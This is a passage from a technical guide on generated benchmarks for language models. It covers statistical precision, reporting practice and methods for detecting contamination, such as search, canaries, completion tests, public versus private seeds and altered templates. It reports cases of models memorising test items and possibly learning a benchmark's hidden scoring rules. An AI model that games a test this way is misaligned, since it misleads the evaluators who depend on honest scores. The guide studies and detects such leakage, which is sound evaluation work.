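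Długosz and colleagues found that the variants were also harder in that they contained larger numbers than the originals. At the size where the two sets differed most, the share of numbers below that size was 12 percentage points lower in the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues had widened the ranges because many combinations of numbers broke a template's conditions, for example by giving a fractional answer. In the template they printed as an example, the original total of 62 toys became a number between 100 and 500, so the template could not reproduce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in that template right 82.1% of the time with these ranges, and 86.6% of the time with ranges that included the original values.

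Mirzadeh and colleagues had dismissed arithmetic errors as the main cause. Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. The difference is small, but it grows over several steps, to about 2 points if a question takes four calculations and errors are independent.

When Długosz and colleagues added the size of the numbers to their formula, four of the eight drops were no longer significant at the 5% level. The evidence that number size explains these four drops is stronger for some models than for others. The estimated drop shrank a good deal for Phi-3.5-mini. For Gemma-2b it hardly changed, and the p-value rose only from 0.030 to 0.081, so the loss of significance doesn't show that number size explains the drop.

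Phi-2's drop remained after both adjustments, but it is poor evidence that the model couldn't reason. When Długosz and colleagues asked it to write a short Python program and let the computer do the arithmetic, it solved 63% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants, so it could evidently work out which calculations most of the variants needed. The researchers suspected only two models, Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7b, of relying on learned patterns. Both models' drops disappeared under every other prompt format and did not seem to depend on the size of the numbers.

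The larger drops on GSM-NoOp have a different explanation, at least for newer models. The original items were never released, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new distracting remarks for 945 questions. GPT-4o, Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on these questions. However, another model judged only 117 of the remarks truly irrelevant. A remark that last season's bags held 8 kg each, for instance, may leave it unclear which weight to use. On those 117 questions, the drops were 2 points or less and indistinguishable from zero. The filtered sample is small, and a second auditing model kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, but the drops on that selection were also indistinguishable from zero.

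A gap between scores on original and generated items can come from memorisation, a change in difficulty or chance, and sometimes from faulty items. Clustered standard errors help show whether chance could explain the gap. To limit changes in difficulty, the builder should check that each template can produce its original question, and compare the sizes of the numbers in the original and generated items before testing any models. The builder can then use contamination tests to check whether memorisation explains any remaining gap.

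Even with suitable ranges, an average over random items can hide a template's hard cases. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched templates for the names and numbers that were hardest for a given model. The drop in performance from the original questions was up to five times as large on these items as on randomly chosen ones. Changing the probability of each value can therefore change the score, even if the template's logic stays the same.

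### When models should share items

To compare models, an evaluator should normally give them the same items. Models tend to find the same questions hard, and comparing their scores question by question cancels much of this variation. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between models A and B as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × c),

where c is the correlation between their scores. If both standard errors are 3.1 points and the template scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points. With separate templates for each model it would be 4.4. On HumanEval's 164 programming exercises, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that averaging repeated answers as well reduced the error of a paired comparison from 4 points to 1 or 2.

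In a comparison between models, using the same templates improves precision much more than using the same seeds. In the example with 50 items per template, giving each model fresh items from the same 100 templates leaves the standard error of the difference at 3.1 points. Evaluators can therefore give each provider its own items with almost no loss of precision, which limits the damage if one provider leaks them. Sharing the exact items helps much more when each template has only one or two items.

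Fresh items remain better for repeated submissions, for retests and after a leak. They also help estimate a model's absolute score. If every model gets the same unusually easy sample, the comparison is still fair but all the scores are too high.

### What to report

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance for testing language models, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. For a generated test, readers need at least the following:

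1. **Seeds.** The evaluator gives the seeds, or a hash of them until the items are retired, and states which models shared items.
2. **Code version.** This covers the generator, the verifier and the scoring code.
3. **Settings.** These include the range and probability of each slot's values, the exact model version, the prompt, the temperature and the number of answers per item.
4. **Items per template.** The count should exclude duplicates, and the number of templates should appear beside the total number of items.
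5. **Errors clustered by template.** For comparisons, the evaluator reports the standard error of the difference and the number of comparisons made, including those that showed nothing.
6. **Scores by template.** These let readers recalculate the error and look for templates that every model fails. For private templates, the evaluator can publish them at retirement.

A score in this form might read "80.0%, standard error 3.1 points, from 100 templates with 50 items each". Writing only "80.0% on 5,000 items" would make the same result look about five times as precise.

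## Testing whether a score is contaminated

A standard error accounts only for chance, so a precise score can still be contaminated. Evaluators can look for contamination directly by searching the training data for test items or getting the model to reproduce them. They can also look for its effect by comparing scores on familiar and unfamiliar items. Researchers designed most of these methods for fixed tests, so the methods work best on exact-item contamination. Same-generator training is harder to detect because the training data may contain no test items.

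### Searching the training text

In 2020, OpenAI tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random additions and 2,000 random subtractions of numbers with up to three digits, then searched its training text for each problem in symbols ("345 + 678 =") and in words ("345 plus 678"). The search found 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions. GPT-3 had solved about 80% of the additions, so memorizing those 17 could explain very little of its score. Some of its mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also suggested that it was calculating its answers.

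The search would have missed "345 and 678 make 1,023", and it looked only for the sums on the test. If the match rate of 17 in 2,000 is typical, GPT-3's training text contained about 8,500 of the million possible additions in one of the two forms searched for. The model could have learned to add from them, which is fine for a test of addition. On a test of general reasoning, the same kind of practice would inflate the score, and the search would still find almost no matches.

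Filters that look for shared runs of words work poorly on short generated questions. A common threshold is 13 words, and "Maria has 34 apples and buys 58 more, how many now?" has only 11, so the filter can never match it. With a threshold of eight words, the last eight words of the question match every training question in which someone buys 58 apples. If a model had trained on 10,000 random questions of this form, the filter would flag nearly every test question, although only about 6% would be true repeats.

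A better search replaces the slots with wildcards, so it finds the template's wording with any name and any two numbers. This can detect training on questions from the same generator if the developer used the public version. It fails if someone has rebuilt the generator with different wording, such as pears instead of apples. Spiesberger and colleagues found that standard filters also miss items that pose the same problem in different words.

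Benchmark builders can add a canary, a long random string that appears nowhere else, to their files so that developers can filter them out of training data. To check whether a model was trained on the files anyway, an evaluator who can read its token probabilities can compare the canary with 999 other random strings of the same form. A model that wasn't trained on the canary has a one in 1,000 chance of giving it the highest probability. This test can show that a model was trained on a generator's code or sample files, but not that a developer ran the code to make new training items, because those items don't contain the canary.

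All text searches need access to the training data, or at least to a web archive that probably overlaps with it. A public service, *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, checks submitted benchmarks, but evaluators should submit only items that are already public. For models with open training data, a search can find definite cases. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 108 problems from APPS, a programming benchmark, in the training data of StarCoder-7B. The model's success rate on those problems was 4.9 times its rate on the others. Some of that difference may reflect difficulty, since easy problems are probably copied online more often.

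### Asking the model to finish a question

If the training data is secret, an evaluator can show the model the start of a test question and see whether it produces the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with several sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly:

| Model | Problems | First 80% shown | First 60% shown | First 40% shown |
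|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

The test needs the newer problems as a control because a model can guess the endings of a few problems it has never seen when 80% of the text is visible. With 60% visible, Qwen completed more than half of MATH-500 and none of the newest set, which is very hard to explain without contamination. Given only this partial text, Qwen also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

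This test seldom works on generated items, because a model can't have memorised text that did not exist when it was trained. It is useful only if somebody published a set of items, or at least the seed, before then. For published items, the evaluator knows how often a model would guess correctly by luck, which isn't the case for human-written questions. Suppose the evaluator shows a model "Maria has 34 apples and buys" and asks it to continue. A model that knows the template but has never seen this item has a 1 in 90 chance of giving the correct number, 58. On 200 published items it should therefore get about two numbers right. Getting ten or more right would happen by luck in only about one in 10,000 such tests, so it would be strong evidence of exact-item contamination.

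If a template's fixed words include an odd phrase and a model supplies it without having been shown an example, the model has probably trained on the generator's output or code. A phrase like "how many now?" is too ordinary to prove this, and the test also fails if a developer rewords the practice questions.

### RandomCalculation as a control

Wu and colleagues also used a generator to investigate why RLVR improved Qwen2.5 models' results on MATH-500 even when rewards were given at random. Other researchers had found this effect, and had found that Llama benefited little or not at all. Qwen might have been so good at mathematics that almost any training would bring out its ability, or the training might have helped it retrieve memorised answers. To test which explanation was right, Wu and colleagues needed problems that Qwen could not have memorised.

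Their generator, RandomCalculation, builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of those numbers. There are 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps, all created after Qwen2.5's release. One of the five-step problems is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

which equals 8586.000365 to six decimal places. Models hardly ever get all the decimals right, so a simple right-or-wrong reward would nearly always be zero. The researchers gave partial credit instead. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, the reward is

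1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, 8587 earns about 0.50 and 9000 earns 0.48.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of one length and validated it on the other 300. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Reversed rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined its performance. They concluded that contamination was the main reason random rewards had seemed to work on MATH-500.

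The completion results are strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500. The RandomCalculation results are weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gains, because newness is not the only difference between the two benchmarks. RandomCalculation tests long calculations instead of competition mathematics, and it uses a different, partial-credit reward. New versions of MATH-500 problems, with the original reward, would have been a closer control. Part of the MATH-500 gain also didn't come from recalling answers. The untrained model scored much higher without the chat format that the researchers used in training, and Wu and colleagues found that training largely brought its score back up to that level.

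RandomCalculation is also clean only for models older than it. Its code is public, so a later model could have been trained on it, and a new study would need a new control.

### Letting the model write out the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a more demanding test for base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, as in an ordinary evaluation, but let it keep writing after it answered. A base model usually continues with more questions in the same style, and the researchers counted how many of these matched other items in the test set. A match had to include the full question, all the answer options or accompanying text, and the correct answer, and could differ only in capitalization and spacing.

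One study tested four models released in 2026 on 20 fixed benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval with the reference solutions, 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K. It often produced the items in the order of the test file, and in one HumanEval problem it reproduced the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

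To measure the effect on scores, the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. The adjusted scores are a harsh lower limit, because a model may be able to solve an item it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions could still count as correct. ERNIE solved about 86% of those, compared with 92% of the questions it had reproduced. It also solved all six HumanEval problems that it had not reproduced. These results suggest that memorisation raised the scores much less than the adjusted figures imply, unless the remaining items had leaked too.

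The absence of a match doesn't show that an item is clean. ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of HumanEval+, which uses the same problems as HumanEval but different reference solutions. A match doesn't always prove leakage either. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, including two that had reproduced little of anything else.

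Generated items have the WinoGrande problem on a larger scale. Any competent base model shown a few apples questions will write more of them, and some will match test items by chance. If it wrote 10,000 random ones, it would reproduce about 6% of any test from that template. For a generator with 10¹⁵ equally likely items, chance matches would be negligible, so even a few matches would be strong evidence that a published file had leaked. But if the evaluator has kept the seed private and nobody has leaked the items, the model has no test items to reproduce, and it would pass this check even after training on a million other items from the same generator.

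Similar methods may reveal whether a model has been exposed to a hidden verifier. Schaeffer and Räuker looked for signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, had learned the hidden scoring rules of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work in a command line. In a partial replication, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that the model mentioned rules it had not been given on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on 1. Some rules can be guessed. For example, one task asked for four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the model listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, but textbooks give standard ranges for choral voices. Stronger evidence is that Kimi K3.1 Pro continued to follow a hidden rule after Schaeffer and Räuker edited the task to contradict it. An evaluator could likewise ask a model for a private generator's list of names or number limits, which would be hard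 to guess exactly.

Models other than base models also recite fixed tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives training leakage as one reason for abandoning a popular set of programming tasks, and discusses contamination in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

### Measuring the model's confidence

A model may have trained on a text without being able to reproduce it, so some tests check for subtler signs. The simplest use perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Zhao and colleagues point out that low perplexity may only mean that the text is ordinary. They report that an earlier detector based on perplexity was right only 40% to 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

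One method trains a second model on half of a programming benchmark, so that researchers know exactly which problems it has seen. A classifier then learns how the second model's answers to familiar and unfamiliar problems differ, using perplexity, similarity to the reference solution, and whether the program passes its tests. On StarCoder-7B, the method detected more than 65% of the 108 known leaks. The usefulness of such a result also depends on how many clean problems are wrongly flagged. If 108 of 5,000 problems had leaked and the method wrongly flagged a tenth of the clean ones, it would produce about 70 correct flags and 489 false ones.

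This approach has an additional problem with generated items, because a model trained on 10,000 apples questions will assign high probability to any apples question, whether or not that question was in the training data. It is probably better to test whether the model was trained on the family of items as a whole. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a suitable method, which measures the model's confidence in a sample with and without other samples from the same dataset in the prompt. The added samples usually raise confidence if the dataset is new to the model, because they provide information about what the dataset looks like. If the model trained on the dataset, they add little and may even lower its confidence.

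In principle, this comparison could reveal whether a model was trained on questions from the same generator, even when the evaluator uses only new items. A model that has already seen 10,000 of the generator's word problems about apples has little to learn from five more examples. But a model may also need no examples because the wording is simple, so the evaluator should run the same comparison on a model older than the generator. The method needs token probabilities, which only some hosted services provide.

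### Comparing public with private seeds

An evaluator with a generator can also test for contamination by publishing the items from some seeds, keeping others private, and later comparing a model's scores on the two sets. Both sets come from the same templates with the same probabilities, so a model that has seen neither should do equally well on both, apart from chance. A significantly higher score on the public set is evidence of exact-item contamination.

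PARAMETR-Bench, a small suite of generated physics tasks from 2026, was built partly to test this method. In one task, an AI agent analyses simulated observations of galaxies to work out how fast an imaginary universe is expanding. The generator draws a new expansion rate each time, from a range centred away from the real value, so the agent can't rely on the textbook figure. To make a leak as likely as possible, the developer published four seeds along with their images, tables and answers, because web crawlers are more likely to copy files than to run a program. The developer kept four other seeds private to see whether comparing scores on the two sets would detect a leak.

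The first four models took both versions of the test in May 2026, before any of them could have trained on the published set. A leak can show up only in models trained later, so the developer plans to compare the scores again about a year after publication. The early scores help show whether one set happens to be harder than the other.

The experiment can detect only a very large effect. There are four tasks, so each set of four seeds has 16 task instances. Suppose that scores on individual instances have a standard deviation of s = 0.3, or 30 percentage points. The number of instances needed in each set to detect a gap of d is

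n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d².

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. This leads to the following requirements:

| Real gap between the sets (points) | Instances needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 30 | 16 |
| 20 | 35 |
| 10 | 141 |
| 5 | 565 |
| 2 | 3,532 |

With 16 instances in each set, the test can reliably detect only a gap of at least about 30 points. The responses are marked on about 1,900 criteria per set, which makes the test look much larger than it is. All the criteria for one instance depend on the same analysis, so an early mistake can cause many failures. If the criteria were independent, the test could detect a gap of about 4.5 points.

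Contamination could easily produce a gap below 30 points. Suppose a model solves 60% of new items and all the items it has memorized. If it has memorized a tenth of the public set, its score there rises by only 4 points. Comparing scores task by task and running more seeds would help detect smaller gaps, although each extra run of a long agent task costs money.

Short questions take much less compute to run. In the previous section's example of 5,000 items, each score has a standard error of 0.4 points for new items from the same 100 templates. The gap between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the evaluator can reliably detect a gap of 1.4 points.

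The comparison works only if the private set stays private. PARAMETR-Bench's private items have already gone to the providers of the four hosted models. If a provider trained its next model on both sets, the gap would shrink or disappear. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing new private seeds for each round, but then the early scores can no longer be used as a check on difficulty.

Even a very precise comparison can't rule out that a model was trained on questions from the same generator, because that training raises both scores. In Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment, such a comparison would have shown a gap of less than a point, even though training had raised the scores by more than 20 points.

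### Changing the rules, the template or the generator

To detect whether a model has practiced on a generator, the evaluator has to test it on questions the generator doesn't produce. These questions should require the same skill but change whatever else the model might rely on. New names and numbers expose memory of particular items. A new rule, such as Maria selling apples, exposes a habit of adding the two numbers. A new template may expose reliance on a fixed wording, and a separately written generator may expose reliance on statistical patterns, as it did for BERT in the SimpleLogic experiment.

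Lo and Lo applied this idea to coding agents in MaxxBench, which appeared in October 2026. They started from DeepSWE, a Datacurve benchmark that Epoch AI describes as 113 long programming tasks, written from scratch to limit contamination. They changed the requirements or starting code for 89 of the tasks and updated the solutions and tests to match. One change required lowercase filenames. Many agents' scores fell sharply. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

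Both drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Their standard errors would be 6.9 and 6.3 points even if each agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, and the original and altered tasks were unrelated. The drops are 1.9 and 2.5 times these standard errors, and comparing each task with its own altered version should make the errors smaller.

But the altered tasks may be harder. An extra requirement is one more thing to get wrong, and changed starting code may be more confusing than the original. The two agents' drops differ by only 2.5 points. We would expect similar drops if the changes made the tasks harder for every agent, but also if both developers had trained on similar tasks, so the drops alone can't show whether the scores are contaminated. GSM-Symbolic had the same problem, because its variants contained larger numbers than the original questions.

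A reference model that is known to be clean can separate the two explanations. The evaluator runs both models on the old and new items and calculates

excess drop = (suspect's old score − suspect's new score) − (reference's old score − reference's new score).

If a clean model fell by 10 points on MaxxBench, greater difficulty could account for 10 points of DeepSeek's 13.3-point drop, leaving 3.3 unexplained. If the clean model did not fall at all, the whole drop would need another explanation.

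Subtracting percentage points works well only if the two models start from similar scores. DeepSeek's odds of success, meaning its successes divided by its failures, fell by 47% on the altered tasks. The same fall in odds would take one model from 50% to 35% but another only from 95% to 91%. A weak reference model can therefore lose more points than a strong model suspected of contamination, only because of its starting score.

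*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev) uses several reference models to estimate how scores on the original test normally relate to scores on the comparison test. It then checks whether the suspect model's score on the original test is higher than its comparison score predicts. It defines contamination as inflated performance that does not generalise, whatever the training data contained. By that definition, training on questions from the same generator counts as contamination if it raises the benchmark score without a corresponding gain elsewhere.

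Finding clean reference models is difficult. Models released before the generator can't have trained on its output, but they may be too weak to solve many of the items. Open training data can be searched for the generator's items, but few of the strongest models have open training data. If the reference model was also trained on the generator's output, its score will drop too, and the tested model's excess drop will be too small.

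Generators have an advantage here because their difficulty is adjustable. Before testing the suspect model, the evaluator can tune the new template until clean models score about the same on it as on the old ones. This doesn't guarantee that the new items are equally hard for every model, but it removes the most obvious difference. It also helps to make a change that leaves the logic intact, as Xie and colleagues did when they swapped knights and knaves. A clean model might still find liars called knights confusing, though, so even that test needs clean models for comparison.

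The comparison requires many templates. If each of the four scores has a standard error of 3.1 points, and the two models' scores on the same templates have a correlation of 0.5, the excess drop has a standard error of 4.4 points. The comparison could then reliably detect only an excess of about 12 points or more, and adding seeds would hardly lower that threshold.

Running both comparisons helps identify the kind of contamination. If a model does better on public than on private seeds, it has probably trained on the published items. If it does equally well on both but has a large excess drop on new templates, it more likely trained on other items from the same generator. If neither comparison shows a difference, the model may be clean, the tests may be too small, or the new templates may be too similar to the old ones.

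| Test | Detects exact-item contamination? | Detects same-generator training? | What else could cause a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the exact text | Yes, if the copy is word for word | No | Chance repeats from a small item space |
| Search with wildcards in the slots | Yes | Yes, if the wording is unchanged | Ordinary exercises with the same wording |
| Canary | Yes, if the leaked file contains it | Only if the model trained on the published code or samples | Other pages that quote the string |
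| Finishing a question | Yes, if the model memorised the text | Sometimes, from unusual fixed wording | Endings that are easy to guess |
| Writing out other test items | Yes, if the model memorised the text | No | A small item space, or items that resemble each other |
| Confidence with and without examples | Possibly | Possibly | Simple or common wording |
| Public and private seeds | Yes, if the gap is large enough | No | A public set that is easier by chance |
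| New rules, templates or generators, with a clean reference model | Yes, but can't tell it from same-generator training | Yes, if the change breaks what the model relied on | New items that are harder for the suspect than for the reference model |
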